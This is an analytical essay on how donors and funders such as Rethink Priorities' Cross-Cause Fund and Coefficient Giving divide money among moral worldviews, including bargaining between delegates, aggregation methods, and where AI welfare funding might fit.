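Delegates gain most from trade when their spending would otherwise cancel out, as with money for and against gun control. Plant thinks unequal budgets can prevent such trades. He imagines a delegate with £1,000 whose theory favours saving lives and a delegate with £1 whose theory favours a smaller population, and says the richer one might prefer to put up with the £1 of opposition. That rules out only a deal in which the richer delegate moves its whole budget. Suppose poverty relief is worth 0.9 per pound to both, and each moves just £1 into it. The richer delegate loses £1 of life-saving but also £1 of opposition, and both delegates gain 1.8 from the £2 of poverty relief. The other £999 still goes to saving lives.

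Delegates can also trade across different decisions. Plant's donor has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is fine. Plant expects the delegate who thinks it's fine to give way, because she hardly minds, and to ask for something in return later, such as more charity work. She could outvote the other delegate, but would then get no help on the decisions she cares about. This is a plausible account of how people behave, but it is harder to say what one imaginary delegate owes another for an earlier concession.

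### Wagers

In a wager, two delegates agree to shift money between them depending on how some fact turns out. The simplest kind is a bet between delegates who disagree about the facts. Rethink Priorities notes that moral worldviews needn't disagree about facts, so these bets may be rare. A second kind is possible when delegates treat small probabilities differently. One who ignores unlikely outcomes will sell claims on them cheaply to one who doesn't. A third kind is insurance. A delegate who mainly fears mass suffering among copied minds might pay a little every year for the right to a much larger budget if signs of it appeared.

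Delegates can make the bet on machine sentience that Wei Dai's question raised without disagreeing about the odds. Rethink Priorities calls this kind of bet a bet for leverage. Suppose all the delegates agree there is a one in five chance that research will soon show AI systems to be sentient. The digital-minds delegates promise their $10 million to the humans-only delegates if it does not, and want extra money in return if it does.

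At fair odds, the AI welfare delegates would get another $40 million if AI systems prove to be sentient, because a four-in-five chance of receiving $10 million balances a one-in-five chance of paying $40 million. The humans-only delegates have square-root returns, which make them averse to risk, so they would agree to pay at most about $31 million. Under that deal, AI welfare gets $41 million if AI systems prove to be sentient and nothing if they don't. Its average share drops from 10% to about 8%, but it now gets money only when the money can do some good.

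Rethink Priorities thinks wagers may be among the most common bargains, because they require neither shared nor conflicting goals. It also warns that circumstances may change before anyone has to pay.

### Loans and paid work

Loans suit delegates who need their money at different times. Suppose the digital-minds delegates can spend only $2 million of their $10 million well this year, and a malaria grant does 10% more good this year than next. They lend $8 million to the humans-only delegates, who repay $8.4 million a year later. The borrowers gain because $8 million does as much good this year as $8.8 million would next year, and the lenders have an extra $0.4 million to spend once their field has grown. The loan becomes a problem if the donor gives up on digital minds before it is repaid, because her parliament then owes $8.4 million to delegates who no longer have any seats.

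Delegates can trade working hours as well as money. In Lloyd's paper for the Happier Lives Institute, Kathleen has to plan her career and her donations, and divides her credence between a theory that favours global health and one that favours future generations. Each theory's delegate owns a share of her working hours and her wealth. If the future-generations delegate thinks the world most needs climate researchers, and the health delegate thinks it most needs donations, the future-generations delegate buys hours from the health delegate. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credences alone would suggest, and gives all her money to global health.

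AI welfare may be short of people more than money, as Longview believes, so the same exchange could suit someone with the right skills. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 working hours and $50,000 to give away each year, and 10% credence in the digital-minds view. The digital-minds delegates start with 200 hours and $5,000. If they buy time at $50 an hour, they end up with 300 hours and no money, and all her donations go to people or animals. Lloyd points out that some careers can't be divided. If AI welfare research were worth doing only full time, the digital-minds delegates would have to buy the other 1,800 hours with $5,000 and whatever the job paid. The other delegates might well refuse, and she would then spend all her hours on other work and give a tenth of the proceeds to AI welfare.

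## The Cross-Cause Fund and Donor Compass

The donor with three causes could give digital minds anything from nothing to 96% of her budget, depending on the decision rule. Rethink Priorities faced the same problem with real donations when it launched the Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, and it responded by running several rules and averaging the results.

The fund pools donors' money and passes it on to other philanthropic funds. Donor Compass, launched at the same time, is a short online quiz that runs a version of the same model on the user's own assumptions. An advanced mode lets users set every input themselves. At launch the model covered eight funds:

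- **Global health and development:** GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund.
- **Animal welfare:** the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two funds run by The Navigation Fund, one for farm animals in general and one for cage-free policies.
- **Global catastrophic risks:** Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons policy and for AI safety, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks.

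Rethink Priorities charges no fee. Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reported a first distribution of more than $700,000.

### How the model scores a fund

In the launch version, each fund had a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods ran from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and the risk profiles ranged from plain expected value to giving heavy extra weight to harm. Each cell held an estimate of what the fund achieves. Health funds were measured in years of life saved, years of illness averted and one-year doublings of a person's income. Animal funds were measured in years of suffering averted for each kind of animal, and catastrophic risk funds in expected years of life saved.

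The model then applied 14 worldviews to the grids. Each worldview consisted of:

- a moral weight for each kind of effect, with a year of human life set at 1
- a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each time period
- a risk profile, which picked the column of the grid to use
- an AI-risk discount, which cut the scores of funds that don't work on AI risk, because an AI catastrophe might wipe out what they achieve

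For each kind of effect, the model multiplied the estimate for each period by that period's discount factor, added up the results and multiplied the total by the moral weight. A fund's score was the sum over all its effects.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples from a March 2026 dataset. One worldview in it counts only humans, takes risks at face value and applies discount factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 to six time periods. GiveWell's estimates for lives saved in those periods are 11,706, 910, 325, 65, 0 and 0. The weighted sum is about 12,900, and GiveWell's other effects bring its score to about 20,000.

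Sentinel Bio's score under the same worldview is about 10^31. Its work might prevent human extinction, so the score includes a share of all the lives that would follow, on the order of 10^32 life-years after the 500-year mark. A discount factor of 0.1 reduces this only tenfold.

The risk profile can reverse this. A profile called "upside sceptical" gives full weight to a fund's simulated results up to the 97.5th percentile, 1% weight at the 99th, and none from the 99.9th upwards.

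| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

GiveWell's score hardly changes because its simulated results lie close together, but the catastrophic-risk funds' scores go from enormously positive to enormously negative. Rethink Priorities says the model then treats these funds' most likely outcome as "slightly harmful", which doesn't fit a score of −2.71 × 10^31. A likelier explanation is that the profile trims only the best outcomes. It keeps the small chance that a grant makes extinction more likely, and without the best cases, that chance dominates the average. Someone who distrusts extreme forecasts in general would presumably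 want to trim both ends.

### From 14 worldviews to one budget

The model divides the budget in steps of $2 million. At each step it applies an aggregation method to the worldviews to choose which funds receive the money, then lowers those funds' scores to reflect diminishing returns. At launch, the model divided the budget once with each of nine aggregation methods. The final split was the average of the nine results, weighted by Rethink Priorities' credence in each method.

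The methods can give very different results. Suppose a donor with $10 million has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the risk-neutral one. Under the credence-weighted method, also called the moral marketplace, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Under MEC, Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million.

Rethink Priorities says the 80% credence makes no practical difference under MEC, because the sceptical scores are only around 10^4. GiveWell's score is that small, but Sentinel Bio's is huge and negative. Using the table's figures, Sentinel Bio's average score is positive only if the donor has more than about 4.4% credence in the risk-neutral view. Below that, GiveWell gets all the money. Longview's AI fund would need about 96% credence in the risk-neutral view for a positive average. So MEC can be fanatical about avoiding harm as well as about pursuing large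 benefits, and which of these happens depends on estimates of how often a well-meant grant backfires.

At launch, Rethink Priorities' default inputs gave consequentialism 60% of the credence. One commenter thought this far too high and pointed out that the list of worldviews omitted W. D. Ross's theory that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, which they must weigh against one another. Five of the 14 worldviews, together holding 30% of the credence, ignored all effects more than 100 years away. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any one allocation method more than 50% of the weight, and favours bargaining methods such as Nash bargaining.

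The split dated 18 May 2026 assumed a budget of $200 million. It gave 46% to animal welfare, or $92 million, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Global health and catastrophic risks shared the other 54%. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes the large animal share to the number of animals that may suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and evidence that is easier to check than evidence about catastrophes. The share is no larger because some worldviews give great weight to future people, others give little weight to animals, and animal funds run out of good opportunities sooner than health funds do.

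The assumed budget of $200 million is far more than the $700,000 the fund first paid out. Rethink Priorities justifies this by treating each gift as part of the budget of one very large donor. But in its examples, a single worldview funds only Sentinel Bio with $10 million, and gives 40% to the nuclear fund with $100 million. The model would probably produce a more concentrated allocation for $700,000 if that were the whole budget. Planning for $200 million makes sense if enough money will follow, or if other donors are already filling the same gaps.

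### What averaging the methods achieves

Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that aggregation methods give very different results even when the beliefs and facts are the same, and that the evidence for philosophical conclusions of this sort is weak. A donor who accepts both points has no good reason to rely on one method alone.

Averaging limits what any one of them can do. In the illustrative parliament of 50 humans-only, 40 animal and 10 digital-minds delegates, suppose the donor has these credences in five methods:

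| Method | Credence | Digital minds' share under the method | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral marketplace | 40% | 10% | 4.0 points |
| MEC on the raw stakes | 20% | 95.9% | 19.2 points |
| Nash bargaining from the lottery | 20% | 6.0% | 1.2 points |
| My Favourite Theory | 10% | 0% | 0 points |
| Maximin on the raw stakes | 10% | 0.01% | 0 points |

Digital minds get 24.4% of the budget, humans 50.6% and animals 25%. MEC's share can't exceed 20% however high the stakes are, and small changes in the donor's beliefs no longer move the whole budget. Splitting the humans-only view into three parties moves 10% of the money, whereas under My Favourite Theory it moved all of it.

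In the table, nearly four fifths of the digital-minds share comes from MEC, a method she mostly rejects. If she moves ten points of credence from the marketplace to MEC, that share rises from 24.4% to 33%. She needs a reason to give MEC 20% rather than 30%, and it is hard to see what evidence could provide one. Rethink Priorities' inputs have the same problem. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, said the choice of aggregation methods was his own.

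Averaging is itself an aggregation method. It gives each method a share of the money in proportion to the donor's credence in it, as the moral marketplace does for worldviews. A donor who rejects proportional shares for worldviews, perhaps because they ignore the stakes, has the same reason to reject them for methods. She could apply MEC to the methods instead, but she would need a scale for comparing how bad the other methods' errors are by each method's standards.

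The problem of counting theories also applies to methods. With equal credences, cutting nine methods to six would raise each remaining method's share from 11% to 17% without any new evidence about which is right. Grouping similar methods before assigning credences would help, as it does with worldviews.

Averaging the allocations of different methods can also undo the deals that make bargaining attractive. In the earlier example, a donor is torn between funding fertility treatment and funding contraception, and her delegates agree to buy malaria nets instead. If she leans very slightly towards total utilitarianism, bargaining puts all her money into nets, while My Favourite Theory puts it all into fertility treatment. Averaging the two equally gives half to each. The anti-natalist delegate, who gave up contraception so that nobody would fund fertility treatment, then scores −3.5, well below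 her score without a deal.

### What has changed since the launch

Rethink Priorities has since revised the model. Its *Methodology* describes six aggregation methods instead of nine, informed by a report it commissioned from Lloyd, whose work on bargaining from a lottery is relevant to the choice of methods. The model still uses budget steps of $2 million and assumes a total of $200 million.

Several of the inputs are different:

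- A distribution of simulated results, from thousands to millions of runs, represents each fund's effects.
- Two factors replace the single discount for each time period. One is for wash-out, the chance that effects fade or that the future is smaller than assumed. The other is for cluelessness, the possibility that any guess about whether distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary.
- Scepticism about extreme results is now a separate setting from aversion to risk.
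- Each fund has its own multiplier for the effects of transformative AI, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective.
- Each worldview gives the probability that a kind of animal has moral status, separately from how much its welfare counts if it does.

The last change matters most for beings whose sentience is uncertain. In the earlier version, a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain and a chicken that certainly feels half as much as a human could both have a weight of 0.5. The revised model can treat them differently, as a risk-averse worldview should, because a grant for the first chicken may achieve nothing.

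### Which inputs move the split

Rethink Priorities promised a detailed sensitivity analysis soon after the launch. It hasn't published one, and in the later FAQ it still asks readers to check back. For now, the evidence consists of Rethink Priorities' own summary and the worked examples.

According to the summary, views about risk, cluelessness and animals' moral weight affect the split at least as much as the funds' cost-effectiveness does. Small changes in the moral weights for invertebrates can move a lot of money within animal welfare, because there are so many of them. Within catastrophic risks, the split depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each of AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons, and Rethink Priorities is less confident in that part of the allocation than in the rest.

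In one example, changing only the risk profile moved $10 million from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell. In another, worldviews that value animals held 40% of the credence, and the credence-weighted method gave animal funds exactly 40% of a $100 million budget. Better estimates of what a campaign achieves would not change that share unless they changed which funds a worldview ranks first.

An exchange about hens shows how rough the cost-effectiveness figures are. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked where Rethink Priorities got its estimate for cage-free campaigns by The Humane League, an animal charity. Duffy said she had combined an outside evaluator's estimate of 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar with the charity's own figure of 2. She multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15, because campaigns bring reforms forward, and then cut it by 70%, because money spent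 now probably does less than money spent earlier. The combined estimate was about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. While answering, Duffy found and corrected a typing error in the published range. Grilo also noted that the evaluator's figure was an average of past spending and so needed a cut too, which seems right and would lower the estimate somewhat.

### Weight on the far future

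A commenter asked whether the model is very sensitive to whether effects more than 500 years away are given zero weight or some other weight. Rethink Priorities agreed that it can be. With the example figures, a risk-neutral worldview that counts only humans prefers Sentinel Bio to GiveWell if its discount factor for that period is above roughly 2 × 10^−28. No one can hold a belief that precisely, so in practice the choice is between ignoring the far future and letting it determine the result.

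The huge numbers come from an assumption called the "time of perils", that humanity now faces unusually high risks which will drop if it survives them. Without the drop, surviving this century would be worth far less. Suppose the risk of extinction stayed at one in 1,000 every year forever. Humanity could then expect to last about another 1,000 years, and with 10 billion people alive at a time, averting extinction today would save about 10^13 life-years. The model's figure is at least 10^19 times larger. Rethink Priorities lists alternative paths for the risk and a discount that grows with distance in time as possible improvements.

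The model's main defence against far-future stakes dominating the result is that some of its 14 worldviews ignore the far future, so no single setting decides the outcome. This works under the marketplace but not under MEC, so the strength of the defence depends on the credence in each method.

Grilo objected that the model treats uncertainty inconsistently, because it includes effects 500 years away but leaves out effects on soil animals. Cage-free reforms change how much feed hens need, and so how much cropland there is. He estimates that the effect on ants and termites in the soil could be much larger than the effect on the hens, in an unknown direction. Rethink Priorities answered that researchers have established ways to model extinction risk and mostly agree that extinction would be bad, while nobody has a comparable method for soil animals. Agreement about direction does distinguish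 the two cases, but less than it seems to. The upside-sceptical scores in the table are negative because the direction of these grants' effects is uncertain too. Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought the model should leave out both kinds of effect.

### Tiny weights for animals

The quiz in Donor Compass offers four answers to the question of how much animals should count. The lowest, that only humans matter, gives animals zero weight. The next lowest counts a shrimp as 0.1% of a human, after allowing for the chance that it isn't sentient. Grilo pointed out that many people believe something in between. If welfare were proportional to neuron count, a shrimp would count for about a millionth of a human.

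The gap can reverse the ranking. Suppose that, for the same money, a shrimp project averts an illustrative 100 million years of shrimp suffering and GiveWell scores 20,000. At a weight of 0.1%, the shrimp project scores 100,000 and beats GiveWell. At a weight of one millionth, it scores 100 and loses. A user who thinks shrimp matter a tiny amount has to choose an answer that misrepresents either her principle or her priorities.

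Grilo suggested raising the neuron ratio to a power that users could set from 0 to 2. A power of 0.188 roughly reproduces Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges and puts a shrimp at about 0.07, while a power of 1 puts it at a millionth. Davis replied that the quiz had to be simple and that people with detailed views should use the advanced mode. That answer is reasonable for Grilo, but less so for someone with a hunch that shrimp hardly matter. A user of Rethink Priorities' advanced mode also complained that it lacked explanations.

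### The discount for AI

At launch, the model cut the cost-effectiveness of every fund outside AI safety by 40% to account for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe or change the world so much that today's projects become pointless. Davis based the figure on his own judgement and on informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies. He said he would like to replace it with a proper survey.

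One commenter was sceptical about giving 46% to animal welfare when AI is advancing so fast. Davis answered that raising the discount to 90% barely changes the animal share. It doesn't increase AI's share much, and it reduces the total for catastrophic risks because the discount also applies to the biological and nuclear funds.

The example scores help explain this. On the risk-neutral worldview, Sentinel Bio scores about ten times as high as Longview's AI fund, so it is still slightly ahead after a 90% cut. On the upside-sceptical worldview, the AI fund's score is negative, so cutting the other funds' scores doesn't make it attractive. A uniform cut also doesn't change how health funds rank against animal funds. The size of the discount therefore makes little difference to the result, but the result depends on the estimate of what AI grants achieve, which is probably one of the least certain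 numbers in the model.

The separate multipliers in the revised version address part of the complaint. AI might make monitoring farms much cheaper, as Davis suggested, which would justify a multiplier above 1 for animal funds. Pandemic protective equipment might also be more valuable if AI raises biological risks.

### The research team's background

Laing was most concerned about who built the model. He asked Claude to rank the research team's interests, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare while none had a special interest in global health. Two had worked on the Moral Weight Project, which produced the animal weights. He also noted that Davis had once helped manage the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which receives 13% of the money.

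Davis said that Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in global health research, and Rethink Priorities' global health staff had commented on the assumptions. Davis thought no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased on the question, and that publishing the inputs lets critics point to specific mistakes. He compared Laing's argument to faulting GiveWell for employing malaria experts, when it may employ them because malaria matters.

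Laing's mistake about the team was understandable, since Rethink Priorities says the project team comes mostly from two groups, including the one he looked up. He answered that economists as able as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman could do excellent work and reach opposite conclusions, so backgrounds matter even when nobody has made an error.

Davis's best argument is that the model would be hard to tilt on purpose, because many inputs affect the result in ways nobody can foresee. But he names animal weights and the cost-effectiveness of each area as exceptions. Rethink Priorities counts the animal weights among the inputs that matter most, so his argument is weakest where a tilt would have a large effect. Someone who shares Laing's worry can rerun the model with lower animal weights, which is a better test than counting advocates. A rival model from a different team would be better still,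 and Davis said he wished one existed.

Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund, all of which run funds that the Cross-Cause Fund supports. It discloses these links and says it has no role in the three organizations' grant decisions.

### What adding digital minds would take

At launch, Rethink Priorities listed digital minds and AI welfare, wild animal welfare, and economic growth as possible longer-term additions. They are still only under consideration, and democracy protection and climate change are ahead of them in the queue.

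A suitable fund is the easiest requirement to meet. Longview already runs a Digital Sentience Fund, and the Cross-Cause Fund already supports two other Longview funds. Macroscopic Ventures, which also funds digital sentience work, is on Rethink Priorities' list of funds to vet. But Longview's $2.5 million backlog of vetted projects would absorb little more than one of the model's $2 million steps. The model stops allocating money to a fund once its returns reach zero, so unless the field has grown a good deal, digital minds would get 1% or 2% of the $200 million, however strongly the worldviews favoured them.

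A cost-effectiveness estimate is much harder. Rethink Priorities would first have to choose a unit. For chickens it uses years of suffering averted, but calendar years fit poorly with minds that may run very fast, or for only a few seconds at a time. It would then have to simulate what a grant achieves, including the chance that it backfires, and most of the inputs are missing. Most grants in this field also pay for research or training. The Cross-Cause Fund doesn't yet cover funds for research that reduces uncertainty, though Rethink Priorities hopes to add some. Unless the model valued what donors learn, it would score much of the Digital Sentience Fund's work at close to zero.

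Shiller's projections of digital minds run to 2050, so a grant that improved how those minds are treated could count even on the five worldviews that exclude everything more than 100 years away. Extinction-risk funds get most of their value after that point. On the upside-sceptical worldviews, though, a digital-minds fund would probably lose value much as Sentinel Bio does, since most of its expected value would come from a few scenarios with vast numbers of minds.

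Each worldview would also need a probability that digital minds have moral status and a weight for their welfare if they do, which makes 28 numbers for 14 worldviews. The separate probability would represent doubt about sentience, which had no proper place in the 2024 parliament tool. But Rethink Priorities would still have to choose between giving every worldview a probability of 0.1 and giving a tenth of the credence to a worldview that is certain digital minds have moral status. That choice made a large difference under the marketplace in the 2024 tool.

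The existing funds would also need new estimates. Longview's AI safety grants may affect how companies monitor, restrict and shut down AI systems, and if those systems can suffer, the AI fund's score should include the effects on them. The model leaves out such indirect effects, but Rethink Priorities plans to add them later in 2026.

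## How large funders divide money between worldviews

The Cross-Cause Fund used a published model with 14 worldviews to allocate its first $700,000. Coefficient Giving has no such formula, but it practises worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several worldviews that a funder finds plausible. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and its largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

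### The 2016 argument

Karnofsky set out the reasoning in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), while he was running Open Philanthropy. He started with the case against dividing the money. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as good as the charity if a hen's year counts as much as a human's, 100 times as good if it counts a hundredth as much, and worthless if it counts for nothing.

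The two grants do equal good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought the true ratio was unlikely to be near that. One worldview is therefore probably far better than the others. A funder who only wants to maximise expected good could put all its money behind its best guess, because failed grants don't bankrupt a philanthropist the way failed investments can bankrupt an investor.

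His main reply is that returns diminish. For causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving the whole budget to the best worldview does 10 units of good, while splitting it evenly does 5 + 9 = 14.

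The best budget is uneven. If ten times the money always does twice the good, it gives 53% to the leading worldview and about 5% to each of the other nine, and does 15.7 units of good. But if the leader were 10,000 times as good as the rest, the other nine should share less than $2 of every $100,000. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one worldview is orders of magnitude ahead, but he thought the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark" once he allowed for doubt about his whole way of estimating value. The argument mostly depends on that judgement, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures for hens. Those put the two causes 100 to 10,000 times apart on any view that gives hens much weight.

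Karnofsky also offered an argument that needs no common scale for comparing values. Suppose ten people with different values must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich, and each is equally likely to be the one. The rich person can produce either 2 units for her own cause or 1 unit for each of the ten causes. If she spends only on her own, each person can expect 0.2 units on average for her cause. If they agree to fund every cause, each gets 1 unit for certain. The rich person's cause then gets half of what it could have had, and everyone else's gains. The agreement helps only causes that someone in the group values, though Karnofsky wrote of "people" for simplicity and allowed that the same reasoning might extend to animals.

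The remaining reasons were practical. A funder with staff already working in several causes can expand one quickly if it changes its mind, and those staff can usefully advise donors with other priorities. Karnofsky thought none of these reasons applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Setting the shares

In a 2018 update on this work, Open Philanthropy came closer to a method. It planned to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own worldview and standard for a good grant. It rejected what it called the default approach, which scores every grant in the same unit. Under that approach, a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, would value a chicken at 0.5% of a human and probably end up funding almost nothing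 but animal causes.

One reason Open Philanthropy gave was a principle about outliers, which it illustrated with made-up figures. Suppose cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, worth 5 human years at the 0.5% rate, while the usual health charity improves one human year for $500. Now suppose a treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. Per dollar, the treatment does 1,000 times as much good as the usual health charity but less than half as much as the campaigns. On the default approach, it gets nothing. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

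It expected several things to affect the size of each bucket:

- **Credence**, perhaps measured as the probability that one would endorse the worldview after a long process of reflection.
- **Value at stake.** With 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another whose grants would be 1,000 times as good if it were true, the second should get more than 20%, though less than a calculation in a single unit would give it.
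- **Fairness agreements**, meaning deals that the worldviews would have made earlier, when they knew less. Long-term causes might get extra money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be higher than expected, for example.
- **Practical goals**, such as keeping a strong team of scientific advisers.

The update also gave tentative allocations. At least half the money would probably go to improving the long-term future. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations, and at least $50 million a year each would go to policy and to scientific research. The 10% was an intuition that the board shared; less than 1% seemed clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

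### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement, names four:

- **Global Health and Wellbeing** looks for measurable gains in people's lives, often among the world's poorest.
- **Global Catastrophic Risk** tries to prevent unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress** funds discovery and innovation whose benefits compound.
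- **Animal-Inclusive** extends moral concern to non-human animals.

Coefficient Giving now thinks the best argument for diversifying is that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. For example, one person may treat human and animal suffering alike while another thinks this misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering, and no exchange rate between the two kinds of suffering would settle their disagreement. Coefficient Giving therefore generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, though it says it has no precise formula. It accepts that this approach will not do as well as possible by any single standard.

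This is close to the proportional shares that Kaczmarek and colleagues defend, but it is less strict. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected stakes, deals and practical goals to affect the shares too.

Critics in the Effective Altruism Forum debate about animal weights objected that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did far more good with its last dollar for animals than with its last dollar for people. Even on the foundation's own lower weights, the gap could approach a factor of ten, a large loss for anyone who accepts those weights. To defend the split, Coefficient Giving has to argue that the worldviews' values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. It admits this is controversial in philosophy.

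The CEO's letter makes that defence harder to apply consistently. It describes a history of trying to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas", so that the last dollar does about the same good everywhere. This makes sense within global health, but doing it across worldviews requires a common scale, which is missing according to the other statement.

These accounts give only a partial breakdown of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that the funder approved more than $400 million to help people and farm animals, roughly 40% of the total. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. For 2026, it set aside $175 million for GiveWell, a little over 10% of what it expects to give.

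### Where digital minds would fit

None of the four worldviews is about digital minds, so if each has its own standard for judging grants, a grant to help AI systems for their own sake has no obvious standard to meet. The animal worldview, as described, covers animals. The standard for Global Health and Wellbeing is measurable gains among people. A catastrophic-risk grantmaker could count mass suffering among machines as an "extraordinary harm", but could also read that category as being about humanity.

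The list isn't fixed. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave science its own money for practical reasons, even where the grants weren't the best choice on any of its worldviews. Science is now part of a worldview of its own. Digital minds could gain a place in at least three ways, and an illustration shows how much the choice matters. Assume a $1 billion budget, equal shares for each worldview and square-root returns within each share. (Worldview diversification doesn't require equal shares, and Open Philanthropy called an even split between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled".)

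| Place for digital minds | Assumption | Money for AI welfare | Who gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four worldviews, as now | $0 | Nobody |
| A fifth worldview | Equal fifths | $200 million | All four others, $50 million each |
| A sentience worldview that replaces the animal one | AI welfare grants score a third as high as animal grants | $25 million | Animals |
| The same sentience worldview | AI welfare grants score three times as high | $225 million | Animals |
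| Part of catastrophic risk | AI welfare grants score a tenth as high as the rest at reducing risk | $2.5 million | Other work on catastrophic risk |

Giving AI welfare a separate worldview protects it from competition with better-measured causes. Open Philanthropy's outlier principle also supports doing this on a small scale, since the first money under any worldview may pay for unusually good work: hiring someone, finding out what there is to fund, and funding the best of it. Karnofsky thought one full-time employee with part-time help from one to three others gave most of the benefit in a new cause. But few people hold the view this worldview would represent, since nearly everyone who would care about a suffering machine also cares about a suffering pig. In 2018, Open Philanthropy saw little room for a human-centred worldview based on the claim that animals aren't conscious, because nobody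 had the evidence to be confident of it. By the same standard, funders should account for doubt about machine consciousness in their estimates rather than by creating a separate worldview.

A sentience worldview fits most people's reasons better, but its split of the money is unstable. In the table, AI welfare's share goes from a tenth of the bucket to nine tenths when one guess changes ninefold, and guesses about digital minds could be off by much more than that. Any money given to AI welfare by mistake would come entirely from farm animals.

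**Placing AI welfare within catastrophic risk** is the easiest option to arrange, since the same companies, researchers and grantmakers deal with both subjects. However, grants would then be judged by how much safer they make people. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* summarises two opposite views of how well that would work. J Bostock argued that granting AI systems' requests for memory and privacy would dismantle the tools people need to control them. Redwood Research argued in the first episode of its podcast that protections for AI systems could make them more cooperative and so improve human safety. A safety standard would fund a good part of AI welfare work if Redwood is right, but if Bostock is right, it would reject the grants that a delegate for digital minds most wants, without anyone having to argue that the machines' interests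 count for less.

A grant that serves two buckets moderately well can fail to meet the standard of either. In the three-cause parliament, sentience research was a good grant for the animal and digital-minds delegates to fund together. With separate buckets, each side would fund its favourite grant instead, unless two programme officers agreed to share the cost of the research.

### Who pays for AI welfare now

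Before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, its main funder, Good Ventures, decided to leave several small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Good Ventures also said that, by default, it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It didn't name the areas in the announcement, but a commenter on the forum version of *An update from Good Ventures* listed the ones they knew about as wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds, and gene editing. Good Ventures later became willing to support digital-minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended, but Open Philanthropy was still deciding where in its portfolio the work should go.

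That has left Longview Philanthropy as the most visible funder. The consortium's 2025 round offered three types of grant, which Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* describes:

- project grants, including seed money for new organisations
- research fellowships, mainly for people with doctorates in technical subjects
- career transition fellowships of a few months

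The Navigation Fund, one of Longview's partners in that round, has since passed its part of this work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

Longview ran the 2026 round under its own name with the same three types of funding. The research fellowships are now open to lawyers, doctors and social scientists on the same terms as technical researchers. Freitas-Groff wrote in *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) that he was relatively more interested than before in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or seem to. He thought researchers had neglected what makes an experience good or bad for a model, compared with whether the model is conscious. He also wanted more work on how trade between AI agents might affect their own interests. Longview said it was less likely to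 fund theoretical philosophy of mind with no connection to such questions.

Longview Philanthropy gave a typical size for the 2026 grants but no total for the round. Its Digital Sentience Fund is one of its private funds for people giving over $100,000, and it sends reports on those funds directly to donors and doesn't publish them. The best available comparison therefore uses upper limits and individual grants.

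| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, everything, 2025 | more than $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, people and farm animals, 2025 | more than $400 million |
| GiveWell, all money directed, 2024 | $397 million |
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety, 2025 | $157 million |
| Longview, everything, 2025 | more than $50 million |
| One Open Philanthropy grant for farm animal campaigns, 2024 | $12.4 million |
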